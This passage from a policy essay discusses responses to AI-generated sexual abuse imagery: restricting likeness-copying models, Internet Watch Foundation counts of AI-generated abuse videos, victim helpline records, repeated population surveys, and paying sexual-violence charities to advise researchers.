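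Qiwei and colleagues go further and propose restricting access to research models that are especially good at copying a person's likeness from a few photographs. This could delay misuse, and conference organisers could encourage it without a new law. But it would make results harder for other scientists to check, including those building defences. Restricting the trained model while publishing the method and test results would be a fair compromise, though a well-equipped company could still rebuild it.

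Better incident data would show whether any of this works. The Internet Watch Foundation already collects such data on child abuse material, which its analysts assess themselves. They identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before (IWF, 2026). The count depends partly on where analysts look, so it doesn't measure everything that exists, but it showed very quickly that realistic video had arrived. There is no comparable public count for adults.

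Helplines for adult victims could keep a record of each case without storing any pictures, noting the date, the tool if known, whether the victim knew the person responsible, and how long removal took. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that shame and fear of further harm keep people from reporting, so the number of cases a helpline records could rise simply because more victims trusted it. Public incident databases have a similar weakness, since they depend on which cases people report.

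A repeated survey would avoid part of that problem. With 16,000 respondents chosen at random, the margin of error on a figure of 2.2% is about 0.2 percentage points, and a second survey of the same size could detect a change of roughly 0.3 points. National statistics agencies could add the question to crime surveys they already run. They would have to word it carefully and offer support to respondents, because some would never have been asked about it before.

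All of these projects need specialists in sexual violence from the first planning meeting, as Qiwei and colleagues recommend. They may know, for example, that a warning sent to a victim's shared email account could alert an abusive partner, a risk an engineer could easily overlook. Support charities rarely have staff to spare, and a researcher who asks for free advice takes time away from victims. Funders could solve much of this problem by paying for the charities' work in every grant. They should also give the charities the authority to stop a study that is causing harm. Researchers who dislike giving an outside partner that power should probably choose a different subject.
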